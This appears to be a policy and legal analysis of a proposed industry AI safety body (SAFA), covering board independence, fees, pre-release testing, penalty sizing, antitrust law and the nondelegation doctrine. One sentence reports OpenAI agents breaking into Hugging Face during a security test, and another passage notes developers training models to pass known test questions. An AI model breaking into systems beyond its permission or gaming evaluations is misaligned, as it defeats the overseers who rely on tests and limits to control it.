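FINRA's by-laws require public governors to outnumber governors from the industry. NERC requires all its trustees except its chief executive to be independent of the companies it regulates. The case for some industry directors is that they know which tests are practical and can get their companies to cooperate, as the utility chief executives on INPO's board could. But with only three founding companies, even a few industry seats would give each a large say over the rules for its two main competitors.

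Independent experts may be hard to find because so many people in AI have worked for a developer, own shares in one or depend on one for research access. The candidates SAFA's planners have discussed illustrate this difficulty. According to 李, the names for the leadership posts include Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; David Friedberg, an investor; and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre, CAISI. Some of the people on the list had not heard from the group.

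Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. He would bring rare expertise, but he would have to leave that board or stay out of decisions about OpenAI. Before Krishnan left the White House, he told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the American drug regulator. Someone with that view might be good at persuading a reluctant administration to accept SAFA but less willing to stop a release.

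A charter could deal with most of these conflicts in a few sentences. Directors would have to sell their shares in AI developers and could not work for one for two years after leaving the board. Only the other independent directors could remove a director, so a founder could not dismiss a director for failing the company's model.

The industry will probably have to provide most of the money. Hassabis wants "substantial" funding so that the body can hire excellent engineers and pay for the computing power for large-scale tests. If three companies split the costs equally, each could threaten to withdraw a third of the budget. NERC avoids this problem in the United States because FERC approves its budget, which electricity users pay for under a fixed formula.

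SAFA could copy the formula even without legal backing. A fee of 0.1% of revenue, payable three years in advance, would raise $70 million a year from a company with $70 billion in revenue. That is most of what INPO spent in 2010, but it would barely affect the company's finances. A percentage fee also charges small developers less, although a founding company that paid most of the fees would presumably want more influence.

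### Testing models or certifying auditors

According to 李, SAFA is planned to support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify independent auditors. The planners had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself.

In-house testing lets one team apply the same tests to every developer's model, so the results are comparable. The team can also keep its questions secret. Hassabis would start with tests written in consultation with developers, but he wants the body to build up its own secret, or "held-out", tests because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them well. However, in-house testing is expensive, and a body that holds unreleased models from several developers would be an obvious target for spies.

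Certifying auditors is cheaper and lets testing expand faster. Several auditors could work at once, and one might spot a danger that another had missed. But if each developer picks and pays its auditor, a strict auditor may lose clients to a lenient one. SAFA's staff would therefore need to repeat some of the tests and withdraw an auditor's certificate if its results were consistently too favourable. To do that, they must know how to test models themselves, so SAFA will need at least a small laboratory whichever option it chooses.

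A 30-day review also requires a much faster appeal than FINRA's, which can take years. A developer whose model failed would want a decision within days, since the model might be out of date before a normal appeal ended. SAFA could keep a panel of three experts on call to hear these appeals, and the model would stay unreleased until they decided.

Because the review would examine only finished products, it would miss some of the most serious recent incidents. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into the code-sharing site Hugging Face during a security test, before any public release. The review also would not cover how developers use powerful models inside their own companies. SAFA's incident reports could fill part of this gap if members had to report what happened during training and testing as well as after release.

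### Dividing the work with CAISI

Some people in SAFA's working group doubt that CAISI has enough resources for increasingly complicated tests of frontier models, according to 李. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported similar worries about CAISI's technical expertise. Some members want to build on CAISI's tests with additional ones, but the group had not decided who would do what.

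It would make sense for CAISI to handle tests that need classified information, such as whether a model helps with nuclear weapons. A private laboratory can't easily check the model's answers, and the government won't want to give it the means. SAFA could concentrate on work that takes a lot of staff time but needs no classified information, such as collecting incident reports, certifying auditors and testing whether a model obeys its instructions.

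Both bodies would want to test models for cyberattack and biological threats, so they should agree in advance what happens if their results differ. Otherwise a developer could publicise only the better result. The safest rule is that the worse result counts until they have found the reason for the difference. Developers would also save time if they could submit a model and its documents once for both.

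SAFA also lacks a public overseer comparable to the SEC. CAISI knows the subject and could retest a sample of the models that SAFA had passed, but has no legal power to overrule SAFA. The SEC, which Bessent's plan would have put in charge, has decades of experience supervising a private regulator but little in testing AI. Amodei now wants the government itself to have the power to block training or releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). That power would make the choice of overseer more pressing.

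### The concerns of open-model developers

The sharpest criticism has come from companies that publish their models' weights or sell smaller models. On 13 September Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect.

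Part of the worry is cost. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, wrote of Amodei's proposals for legislation that big developers can absorb the fixed cost of audits and risk assessments, but that the rules don't suit the many small custom models businesses use. A company might base 50 specialised models on one open model, and paying for 50 reviews could ruin it.

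Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those of start-ups and universities, so most small developers would face no review. According to 李, SAFA's planners likewise didn't expect to cover Meta or many open-model developers in the first round, but could add them once their models reached the threshold. Limiting coverage this way addresses the complaint about cost better than the complaint about influence, because a developer that stays outside SAFA for two years and then crosses the threshold would have to follow rules that its largest competitors had written without it.

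Safety is a good reason to include open models once they are powerful enough. If a tester finds a flaw in a closed model after release, the developer can fix it or switch the model off, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A review before release is therefore more valuable for an open model, and it should test the model with its safeguards removed, as an attacker would use it.

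But such a test may be much harder for an open model to pass, because a closed model can rely on account checks and on filters that users can't remove. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that broad access makes people safer than technical barriers do. Experience with ordinary software gives his view some support, since outsiders find and repair flaws in published code, but they can't repair every copy of a dangerous model. Open-model developers will reasonably suspect that their competitors would like to set a standard that only closed models can meet.

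SAFA could reduce this suspicion by giving open-model developers seats before it writes its first standard. It could also let them see the evidence for each threshold, base their fees on revenue, and count a family of similar models as one unless a change made a model more dangerous. Outsiders would still object on antitrust grounds if competitors kept the power to delay each other's products.

### How large a penalty has to be

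A company that thinks only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it loses. Suppose it gains G from breaking the rule, and the body imposes a penalty S with probability p. On average the company loses p times S, so the penalty deters it only if

p × S > G

Take a developer that skips the 30-day review. In September 2026 unnamed sources put OpenAI's recurring revenue at about $70 billion a year, which OpenAI has not confirmed. One month's revenue would then be about $5.83 billion. If an early release added 2% to that month's revenue, the developer would gain about $117 million. If the body caught and punished half of such breaches, the penalty would have to exceed $233 million. The 2% is only an assumption, but the table shows how much depends on the chance of punishment:

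| Chance of punishment | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 100% | more than $117 million |
| 50% | more than $233 million |
| 25% | more than $467 million |
| 10% | more than $1.17 billion |

The chance of detecting a violation varies by rule. A developer could hardly hide that it had skipped the review, because anyone can see a new model go on sale, so a fine of a little over $117 million might be enough. Giving the testers a milder version of the model than customers get would be much easier to hide, so the penalty should be several times higher. The body can also raise the chance of detection by rewarding employees who report violations or by placing inspectors inside the company.

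FINRA and NERC have never imposed penalties on the scale of the example:

| Penalty | Amount | Share of $233 million |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA's fine on the broker Robinhood, 2021 | $57 million | 24% |
| NERC's maximum for one violation lasting 30 days | $47.5 million | 20% |
| Florida Power & Light's settlement with FERC and NERC over a blackout, 2009 | $25 million | 11% |
| NERC's penalty on a utility for 127 cybersecurity violations, 2019 | $10 million | 4% |

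FINRA described the Robinhood case, in which the broker also had to pay customers about $13 million, as its largest financial penalty ever. None of these amounts would deter the developer in the example, even if it were certain to be caught. They mattered more to the companies that paid them. Robinhood's fine was about 6% of its 2020 revenue of about $959 million. The same share of $70 billion would be about $4.2 billion.

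It would therefore be better to set fines for AI developers as a percentage of revenue than to copy the dollar amounts. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models, or $2.1 billion in this example. NERC's method of counting each violation separately also raises the total, so five violations lasting 30 days each could cost a company up to $238 million.

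The developer's gain is hard to estimate. If half of the extra revenue went on computing costs, the developer would gain only $58 million, and the necessary penalty would fall to $117 million. If the customers it won stayed for a year, it could gain $1.4 billion, and the penalty would have to exceed $2.8 billion. Being first with a much better model might well win customers who stay, so a body that assumed a one-month gain would probably set its fines too low.

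Instead of fining the developer, the body could order it to withdraw the model for a month. For a model that brings in 4% of the company's revenue, this would cost up to $233 million, about the same as the fine in the example. The loss would be smaller if customers moved to the developer's older models and larger if they left for a competitor. The body wouldn't need to estimate the developer's gain in advance, because withdrawing a more successful model would cost the developer more. FINRA's power to bar individuals would also be worth copying, because the threat of losing a career may deter an executive more than a financial loss would deter the company.

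SAFA would have trouble collecting a large penalty without a law. Its members could agree to fines in the membership contract, but a member might resign before paying, and American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far above the actual loss. The contract could keep former members liable for two years, as FINRA's rules do. Each member could also deposit $250 million with an outside trustee when it joined, so that SAFA wouldn't have to collect fines from the member itself.

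Companies would want something in exchange for a deposit of that size. The government could offer not to restrict a model that had passed SAFA's tests unless new evidence of danger appeared. After June 2026 a developer might value that promise highly, since an export control order can stop all sales of a model overnight. TechCentral points out, however, that Hassabis's plan would still let the government issue such orders. A promise from one administration would probably not bind the next, and companies might hesitate to deposit $250 million in return for it.

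## Keeping cooperation between competing AI companies within antitrust law

A body such as SAFA would have competitors agree on when each may sell a product, and fine any that sells too early. Most lawyers would call the same arrangement a cartel in an industry such as cement. Cartel law applies only to agreements, so a developer that delays a model entirely on its own doesn't have this problem. But courts generally treat an association's rules as agreements among its members, so developers can't avoid the problem by working through one.

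Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". The Justice Department can prosecute the worst ones as crimes, and executives can go to prison for up to ten years. Customers and rivals can sue for three times what they lost. Each company in the agreement is liable for the whole amount and can't make the others pay a share. If customers proved that an agreement among six developers had cost them $200 million, they could collect $600 million from any one of the six.

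### Conduct condemned outright and conduct weighed for its effects

An agreement is illegal "per se" if it belongs to a type that nearly always harms competition, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers or limiting output. Companies can't defend such an agreement by showing that it was reasonable. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might treat a coordinated pause in AI development as a limit on output, and so as illegal per se.

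Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which goes roughly like this:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or slowing innovation.
2. The companies show that it also helps competition, for example by letting customers compare products.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

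Plaintiffs usually lose under the rule of reason, so the outcome of a case often depends on whether the court applies it. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied it even to a limit on televised college football games, because teams can't hold a season without agreeing on some rules. AI developers can sell models without agreeing on anything, so they would find it harder to get the rule of reason applied to a similar restriction.

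Safety is a weaker antitrust defence than most engineers would expect. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, saying that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that an industry couldn't argue that competition itself was too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court.

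The wording of an agreement therefore matters. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a joint promise to slow development with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second promise has a benefit to competition that a court can consider, and it leaves the companies free to compete on speed.

### How members turned two safety standards against rivals

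The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote a safety code for boilers that was law in most states. Around 1970, McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. A small competitor, Hydrolevel, sold a version with a short time delay, and in 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller sat on the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped the company draft a letter asking whether the code allowed a time delay. The chairman then drafted a reply suggesting that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe, and ASME sent it on its own letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the reply to discourage customers from buying them.

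In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME itself liable, although its leaders hadn't approved the scheme and the society gained nothing from it. ASME had let volunteers speak in its name, and the court wanted liability to give it a reason to supervise them. In an AI association, an engineer lent by one developer could do similar damage by writing to a customer on the association's letterhead that a rival's model would probably fail the association's tests.

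*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a vote by the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many states and cities adopt. The association was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring in buildings. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel pipe for wiring, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change at its 1980 annual meeting. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

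The steel companies hadn't broken the association's rules, but a jury still awarded a maker of plastic pipe $3.8 million, tripled to $11.4 million under antitrust law. The Supreme Court upheld the judgment against Allied Tube, one of the steel companies. An AI association with three founding members would be even easier to control, since two members could outvote the third without recruiting more voters.

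### Why government encouragement is not a defence

Companies may jointly ask the government for almost anything, including a law that would ruin their competitors. This protection, known as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine after two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, covers the request but not a private agreement to act as if the government had already granted it. AI developers could therefore lobby together for a compulsory 60-day delay, but they might break the law if they agreed to start the delay while Congress was still debating it. Allied Tube claimed the same protection because states often copied the National Fire Protection Association's code into law. The Supreme Court refused because the association was a private body whose members had a financial interest in the result.

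Informal approval from officials doesn't protect companies much either. In the mid-1930s large oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep prices from falling, a practice that had grown up under the industrial codes of the National Recovery Administration (NRA). They argued at their trial that federal officials had known about the buying and encouraged it. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940) the Supreme Court upheld their convictions and ruled that officials' tolerance of the scheme couldn't make it lawful. The White House's reported suggestion that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI agree on standards among themselves wouldn't protect those companies any better.

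A state can shield a private arrangement from federal antitrust law, but only if it stays in control. North Carolina's dental board had eight members, six of them practising dentists. It sent at least 47 letters ordering people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth, a service that dentists also sold. The board was a state agency, but in 2015 the Supreme Court held that this wasn't enough when active members of a market make the decisions. The state must clearly intend to replace competition with regulation, and it must also actively supervise the board. A supervisor has to:

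- review the substance of a decision, not just whether the board followed its procedures
- have the power to veto or change it
- actually do the reviewing
- have no business in the market.

If California set up a frontier AI board run by developers, a state official would have to meet all four conditions before the board could safely delay anyone's model. The doctrine doesn't cover federal schemes, which have to get their protection from Congress. FINRA has some protection because courts have read the securities laws as displacing antitrust law where the two conflict and the SEC supervises the conduct. SAFA's planners want to start without government oversight, so SAFA would have no such protection.

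### Three lawful routes and their conditions

Developers that want more certainty can use procedures that already exist.

| Route | What the companies get | What they still risk |
|---|---|---|
| Review letter from the Justice Department | A statement that it doesn't currently intend to sue | Suits by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), states and private plaintiffs |
| Registration as a research venture or standards body | The rule of reason, and damages limited to the actual loss | Liability for that loss |
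| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence to civil and criminal antitrust claims | Anything done outside the approved agreement |

To get a review letter, the companies must describe the plan in writing before they carry it out and give the department whatever documents it asks for. The department normally publishes the request and its answer. An answer can take months, though in 2020 the federal antitrust agencies promised to answer Covid-related proposals within seven days. In a useful precedent from 2014, the department wrote to the security company CyberPoint that it had no plans to challenge a platform for sharing reports of cyberattacks.

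State attorneys general can pursue antitrust cases even when the Justice Department doesn't. In March 2026 the department settled its monopoly case against the ticket company Live Nation, but a group of states continued the case and won a jury verdict in April, as Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported.

To register a joint research venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, members must notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, naming the parties and describing the venture's purpose. The Act covers research, testing and some joint production. It doesn't cover exchanging prices or sales figures that the venture doesn't need. It also doesn't cover agreements to restrict members' other research, such as a pause in training, unless the restriction protects the venture's own secrets.

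Since 2004, standards bodies have also been able to register if their procedures are open, balance the interests involved and allow appeals. The protection covers the body but not the companies taking part, so it would have reduced what ASME paid in the Hydrolevel case but not what McDonnell & Miller paid.

The Defense Production Act offers the most protection and has the strictest conditions:

1. The president or a delegate finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence.
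2. Officials consult the attorney general and the FTC chairman before bringing the companies together.
3. A federal official runs the meetings at which the companies develop the agreement, with public notice and a full transcript. Officials can close a meeting to the public on limited grounds.
4. The attorney general finds in writing that a less anticompetitive agreement, or none at all, couldn't reasonably achieve the purpose.
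5. The government publishes the agreement, which expires after five years at most unless it is renewed.

Past agreements under the Act helped the government find oil tankers and, during the pandemic, medical supplies. Those agreements increased supply, whereas an AI pause would restrict it. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a pause to prevent large cyberattacks might qualify, but nobody has tried to use the Act this way.

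### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. He wrote that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging", and a footnote quoted by Holland & Knight mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". The Indian Express' version of a Reuters story, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes his request for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

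FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson responded three days later at Georgetown University. He didn't name Anthropic, and he said he was giving his personal opinion, which was that companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the same day that he saw no need for a waiver for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to talk about safety, and compared their work to airlines helping each other with safety.

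Amodei and Lehane disagree less than the headlines suggest. Lehane was defending conversations between companies, which are mostly lawful already. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei also had in mind limits on training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Those limits would need legal protection and would worry Ferguson most. A waiver that covered only conversations would do little that good guidance could not.

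OpenAI's position may be changing. In a memo on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, Ya Libnan reported. If companies set such limits by private agreement, the comparison with airline safety wouldn't protect them from antitrust liability.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has been more welcoming than Ferguson. On 17 September he said that the administration was considering updating its 2014 guidance on sharing cybersecurity information, and that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. None had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached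 Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The companies may have approached other officials, or made their request after Woodward spoke.

Outside the government, opinion also leans against an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said real safety work doesn't need one "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work", as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published anonymous answers from antitrust experts it had consulted in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but wanted official guidance, and one asked for "prompt (!)" replies to requests for review letters. The poll was informal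 and didn't state the number of respondents, but a business lobby had little reason to play down support for an exemption.

Congress came closer to granting an antitrust exemption than most of this debate suggests. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before Amodei's essay. No such exemption seems to have become law by early December. In November Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a dangerous model. The summary in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) mentions no antitrust exemption.

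In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress consider a compulsory pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. A compulsory pause would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. In June, Felstead had recommended a legal duty to stop, calling it the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

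The Justice Department and the FTC have also held a joint inquiry into new guidelines for cooperation between competitors, and several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work. Neither agency seems to have issued guidance on the subject by early December 2026. The Justice Department's memo of 3 December is about how companies should control their own use of AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

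### Four agreements, from test methods to a joint delay

Suppose the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) consider four agreements.

In the first, they agree on common methods for measuring whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Each company still decides what score is acceptable and when to release its model. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and the companies could argue that common methods let customers compare models. The main danger is a repeat of Hydrolevel, with members choosing a method that makes a rival's model look bad. The association can reduce this danger by drafting the methods openly, as SAFA needs to do with its definition of a frontier model, and by keeping a developer's staff from handling questions about a competitor.

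Companies can also test each other's models. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a contract to do this, under which neither would keep the other's data. The contract would cover only models already on sale, so each company would learn little about the other's plans. Elon Musk has suggested that developers test each other's models before release. That would be riskier, because the tester would learn what its rival was about to launch and roughly when.

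The second agreement, an exchange of threat reports, is the safest of the four. The federal antitrust agencies said in their 2014 statement that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to cause antitrust problems if companies left out prices, costs, customers and plans. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act adds a partial antitrust exemption for as long as it stays in force. Reports of jailbreaks and stolen passwords fit the agencies' description well, but warnings about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model don't, because they reveal a developer's progress. The association's staff should at least remove the model's name and release date from those warnings.

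Antitrust officials pay attention even to this kind of exchange. In April 2026, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the antitrust division, was asked about developers' joint work against Chinese copying. He declined to discuss it specifically but said the division monitored such matters in AI.

Under the third agreement, no member would release a frontier model until it had passed a minimum test. Courts accept many product standards, but this one also requires members to promise not to sell something. The outcome would probably depend on whether the test measured a real danger, whether outsiders had a say in it and what happened to a model that failed. If the association only published the result, each developer would still decide for itself whether to release its model. A fine or a ban on release would look much more like a limit on output.

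The risk increases again if members use the test against companies that never joined. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer accused a gas industry association of arbitrarily refusing its new burner a seal of approval, after which gas companies refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the suit go ahead as a per se case. If the FMF's cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, agreed not to host any model without the FMF's seal, a developer of open models could make a similar complaint.

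A joint delay in training or release is the riskiest agreement, because its main purpose is to stop members from competing for a while. In August Ferguson cited near-weekly model releases as evidence of healthy competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A joint delay would interrupt those releases. Customers could claim that they had paid for older models when they should have had better ones.

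Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses if its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the other developers then pause work on similar models. Work resumes once everyone meets defined safety thresholds. Letting each company decide for itself whether to pause carries little legal risk but gives little assurance that any will. A signed agreement carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each company and one auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failure would still stop another's work. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as firm promises, checks and penalties, are also the evidence of an illegal agreement.

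A company's public offer to pause if its competitors do could also raise antitrust problems. It isn't an agreement, but the FTC has acted against companies merely for inviting a competitor to collude. In one case settled in 2006, the company made the invitation during a call with investors. A developer would be safer asking Congress to make everyone pause. Without a new law, the Defense Production Act is probably the only one of the three routes that could protect a binding delay, and the administration would have to support it.

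### A joint delay under EU competition law

The frontier developers sell in Europe, so a delay agreed in California could also break EU law. Article 101 of the EU treaty mentions agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". The European Commission doesn't have to prove actual harm if an agreement restricts competition "by object", which is roughly the European equivalent of a per se violation.

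In the nearest precedent, Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen met for years to discuss systems that clean diesel exhaust, and agreed not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required. The European Commission ruled in 2021 that this was a cartel even though the companies hadn't fixed prices. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million but did not fine Daimler, which had reported the others. AI developers who agreed to a delay would be holding back a technology that might cause harm, whereas the carmakers held back one that would have reduced it. That difference would help the developers justify the delay, but it probably wouldn't stop the Commission from treating it as a restriction of competition.

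The developers could still qualify for an exemption under Article 101(3) if they proved that the agreement improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves some competition in place. They could argue that avoiding a disaster benefits every consumer. The last two conditions would be harder to meet, because a delay that covered every frontier developer would suspend competition over the most important feature of the product. A short delay with a fixed end date, limited to one dangerous capability, would have a better chance than an open-ended slowdown.

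European officials can't waive EU antitrust rules by encouraging a delay. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to "pace the frontier", according to Fladgate. Under EU case law, companies that break the rules with official encouragement are still liable unless a law left them no choice. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, and developers would be wise to ask for it before agreeing to anything. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, or $7 billion on revenue of $70 billion.

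## How far a government may empower or press a private body

An antitrust exemption would let AI developers cooperate, but it wouldn't let them stop a company that refuses to join in. A private body needs government backing to do that. The government can give the body legal authority, or officials can press companies to follow its recommendations, but American constitutional law limits both.

### Lending public power to private bodies

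In *Schechter Poultry* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the convictions of the Schechter family, who ran kosher slaughterhouses in Brooklyn. The convictions were for breaking the poultry industry's code by, among other things, selling an unfit chicken and letting customers pick out individual birds. The law behind this and other industrial codes let the president approve almost any code that an industry proposed. The Court said that Congress couldn't hand its lawmaking power to trade associations, because such a delegation was "unknown to our law". It also held that the code regulated local business beyond Congress's reach.

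A year later, *Carter Coal* dealt with a law that let the largest coal producers and the miners agree on wages and hours that bound every other producer. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026). It objected partly on grounds of fairness, because an official is presumably disinterested, whereas a large coal producer may profit from a rule that ruins a small one.

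Congress then rewrote the law. Boards of coal producers could still propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite* (1940), because the boards worked under the commission's authority and supervision. These cases gave rise to the private nondelegation doctrine, under which a private body may help to govern only if it is subordinate to a public one.

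### How much supervision is enough

The Supreme Court last applied the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). American telephone companies pay into a fund that makes service affordable across the country. A private non-profit company estimates the fund's costs and the telephone companies' revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set each company's contribution. Opponents said that the FCC rubber-stamped the figures. The Court answered that the agency's approval was enough, "regardless of how freely given", because the figures couldn't take effect without it. An agency that approves everything therefore still satisfies the Constitution.

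Penalties are harder to supervise because they can do damage before the agency reviews them. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a court blocked FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before SEC review, because the firm would have lost its business by the time the SEC could reverse the decision. The ruling was preliminary and narrow. FINRA could continue its hearing and could still expel the firm once the SEC had a chance to intervene.

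The current dispute is over the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that Congress chose in 2020 to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under the FTC. Congress copied the FINRA model but did not give the FTC the power the SEC has to change the private body's rules. When the Authority proposed rules on horseshoes, the FTC told objectors that it had no power to question the policy. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the scheme down in 2022, and Congress responded by letting the FTC change the Authority's rules.

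The Fifth and Sixth Circuits, both federal appeals courts, accept that this repaired the rule-making, but they disagree about enforcement. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) held for the Fifth Circuit that the Authority could not investigate, search, fine and sue "without the FTC's say-so". The FTC can reverse a fine at the end of the process, but the fine normally takes effect at once, and a stable under investigation may settle long before any government official sees the case.

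The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same provisions on 17 December 2025, a decision summarised in the State Bar of Michigan's *State of OK v. United States* (2026). The court thought review at the end was enough to defeat a challenge to the whole statute, and noted that the FTC could write a rule requiring the Authority to ask permission first. The federal government has asked the Supreme Court to overturn the Fifth Circuit's ruling. The petitions were still pending on 8 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, so anyone drafting a statute for an AI body should check their current status.

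The SEC can bring its own cases against brokers, so FINRA might survive a ruling like the one against the horseracing scheme. A new body with a weaker public supervisor would be more vulnerable to such a ruling.

Put together, the cases suggest four questions to ask about any proposed body:

1. **Is it really private?** If Congress creates a corporation for public purposes and the government permanently appoints most of its directors, courts may treat it as part of the government. The Constitution's rules on appointing officials may then apply instead.
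2. **Does it use public power?** A developer that obeys only because it signed a contract isn't subject to delegated power.
3. **Who has the last word on the rules?** An agency must approve them and must be able to reject or change them because it disagrees with the policy.
4. **Can an agency stop a penalty in time?** The courts are divided on whether review afterwards is enough, and *Alpine* suggests that it isn't when the penalty could close a business.

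### A private body that can block a model

As a voluntary body, SAFA would hold no public power, so delegation would become an issue only if Congress made SAFA's tests compulsory, as Demis Hassabis suggested for a later stage.

| Design | Likely result under the delegation cases |
|---|---|
| Developers agree by contract to obey the body | No delegation |
| The body recommends and an official decides | Lawful under *Sunshine Anthracite* and *Consumers' Research* |
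| The body blocks a release and an agency can review the decision later | Uncertain, because the appeals courts disagree |
| The body blocks a release and no agency can overrule it | Unlawful under *Carter Coal* |

Suppose SAFA fails a model on 1 March, which immediately blocks its release, and the Commerce Department does not reverse the decision until 1 May. The developer has lost two months of sales and perhaps its lead over its rivals. A court could well see this as the same problem as in *Alpine*.

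Congress could avoid the problem by imposing the delay itself. A statute might forbid developers to release a frontier model until 30 days after submitting it for testing. SAFA would have to report by day 20, and the commerce secretary would have to decide by day 30 whether to extend the delay. If the secretary did nothing, the developer could release the model. Only a government official could therefore make the developer wait longer than the statute requires. But the Commerce Department would need staff who could understand a test report within ten days.

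Who sits on the board also matters. The Fifth Circuit rejected a claim that the horseracing body let financially interested people regulate their competitors, and the trial court had found no proof that its directors had such an interest. That interest would be easy to prove if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic controlled the vote on a model from xAI.

### Private verifiers in California and Illinois

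A government can also recognise private checkers without giving them power over anyone. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two such laws on 9 September 2026.

The first, SB 813, concerns "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) carries the final text. By 1 January 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for designating these auditors and procedures for suspending them. An auditor may take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will formally help shape the criteria.

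No company has to hire a verifier. The main benefit of hiring one is that if someone sues over harm from a model, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. An early version of the bill would have given certified developers a defence against injury claims, a much bigger benefit that would have made a lenient auditor very attractive. The bill changed so much that GovBuddy's summary still describes a state AI commission that the final law doesn't create, so the statute is the more reliable source.

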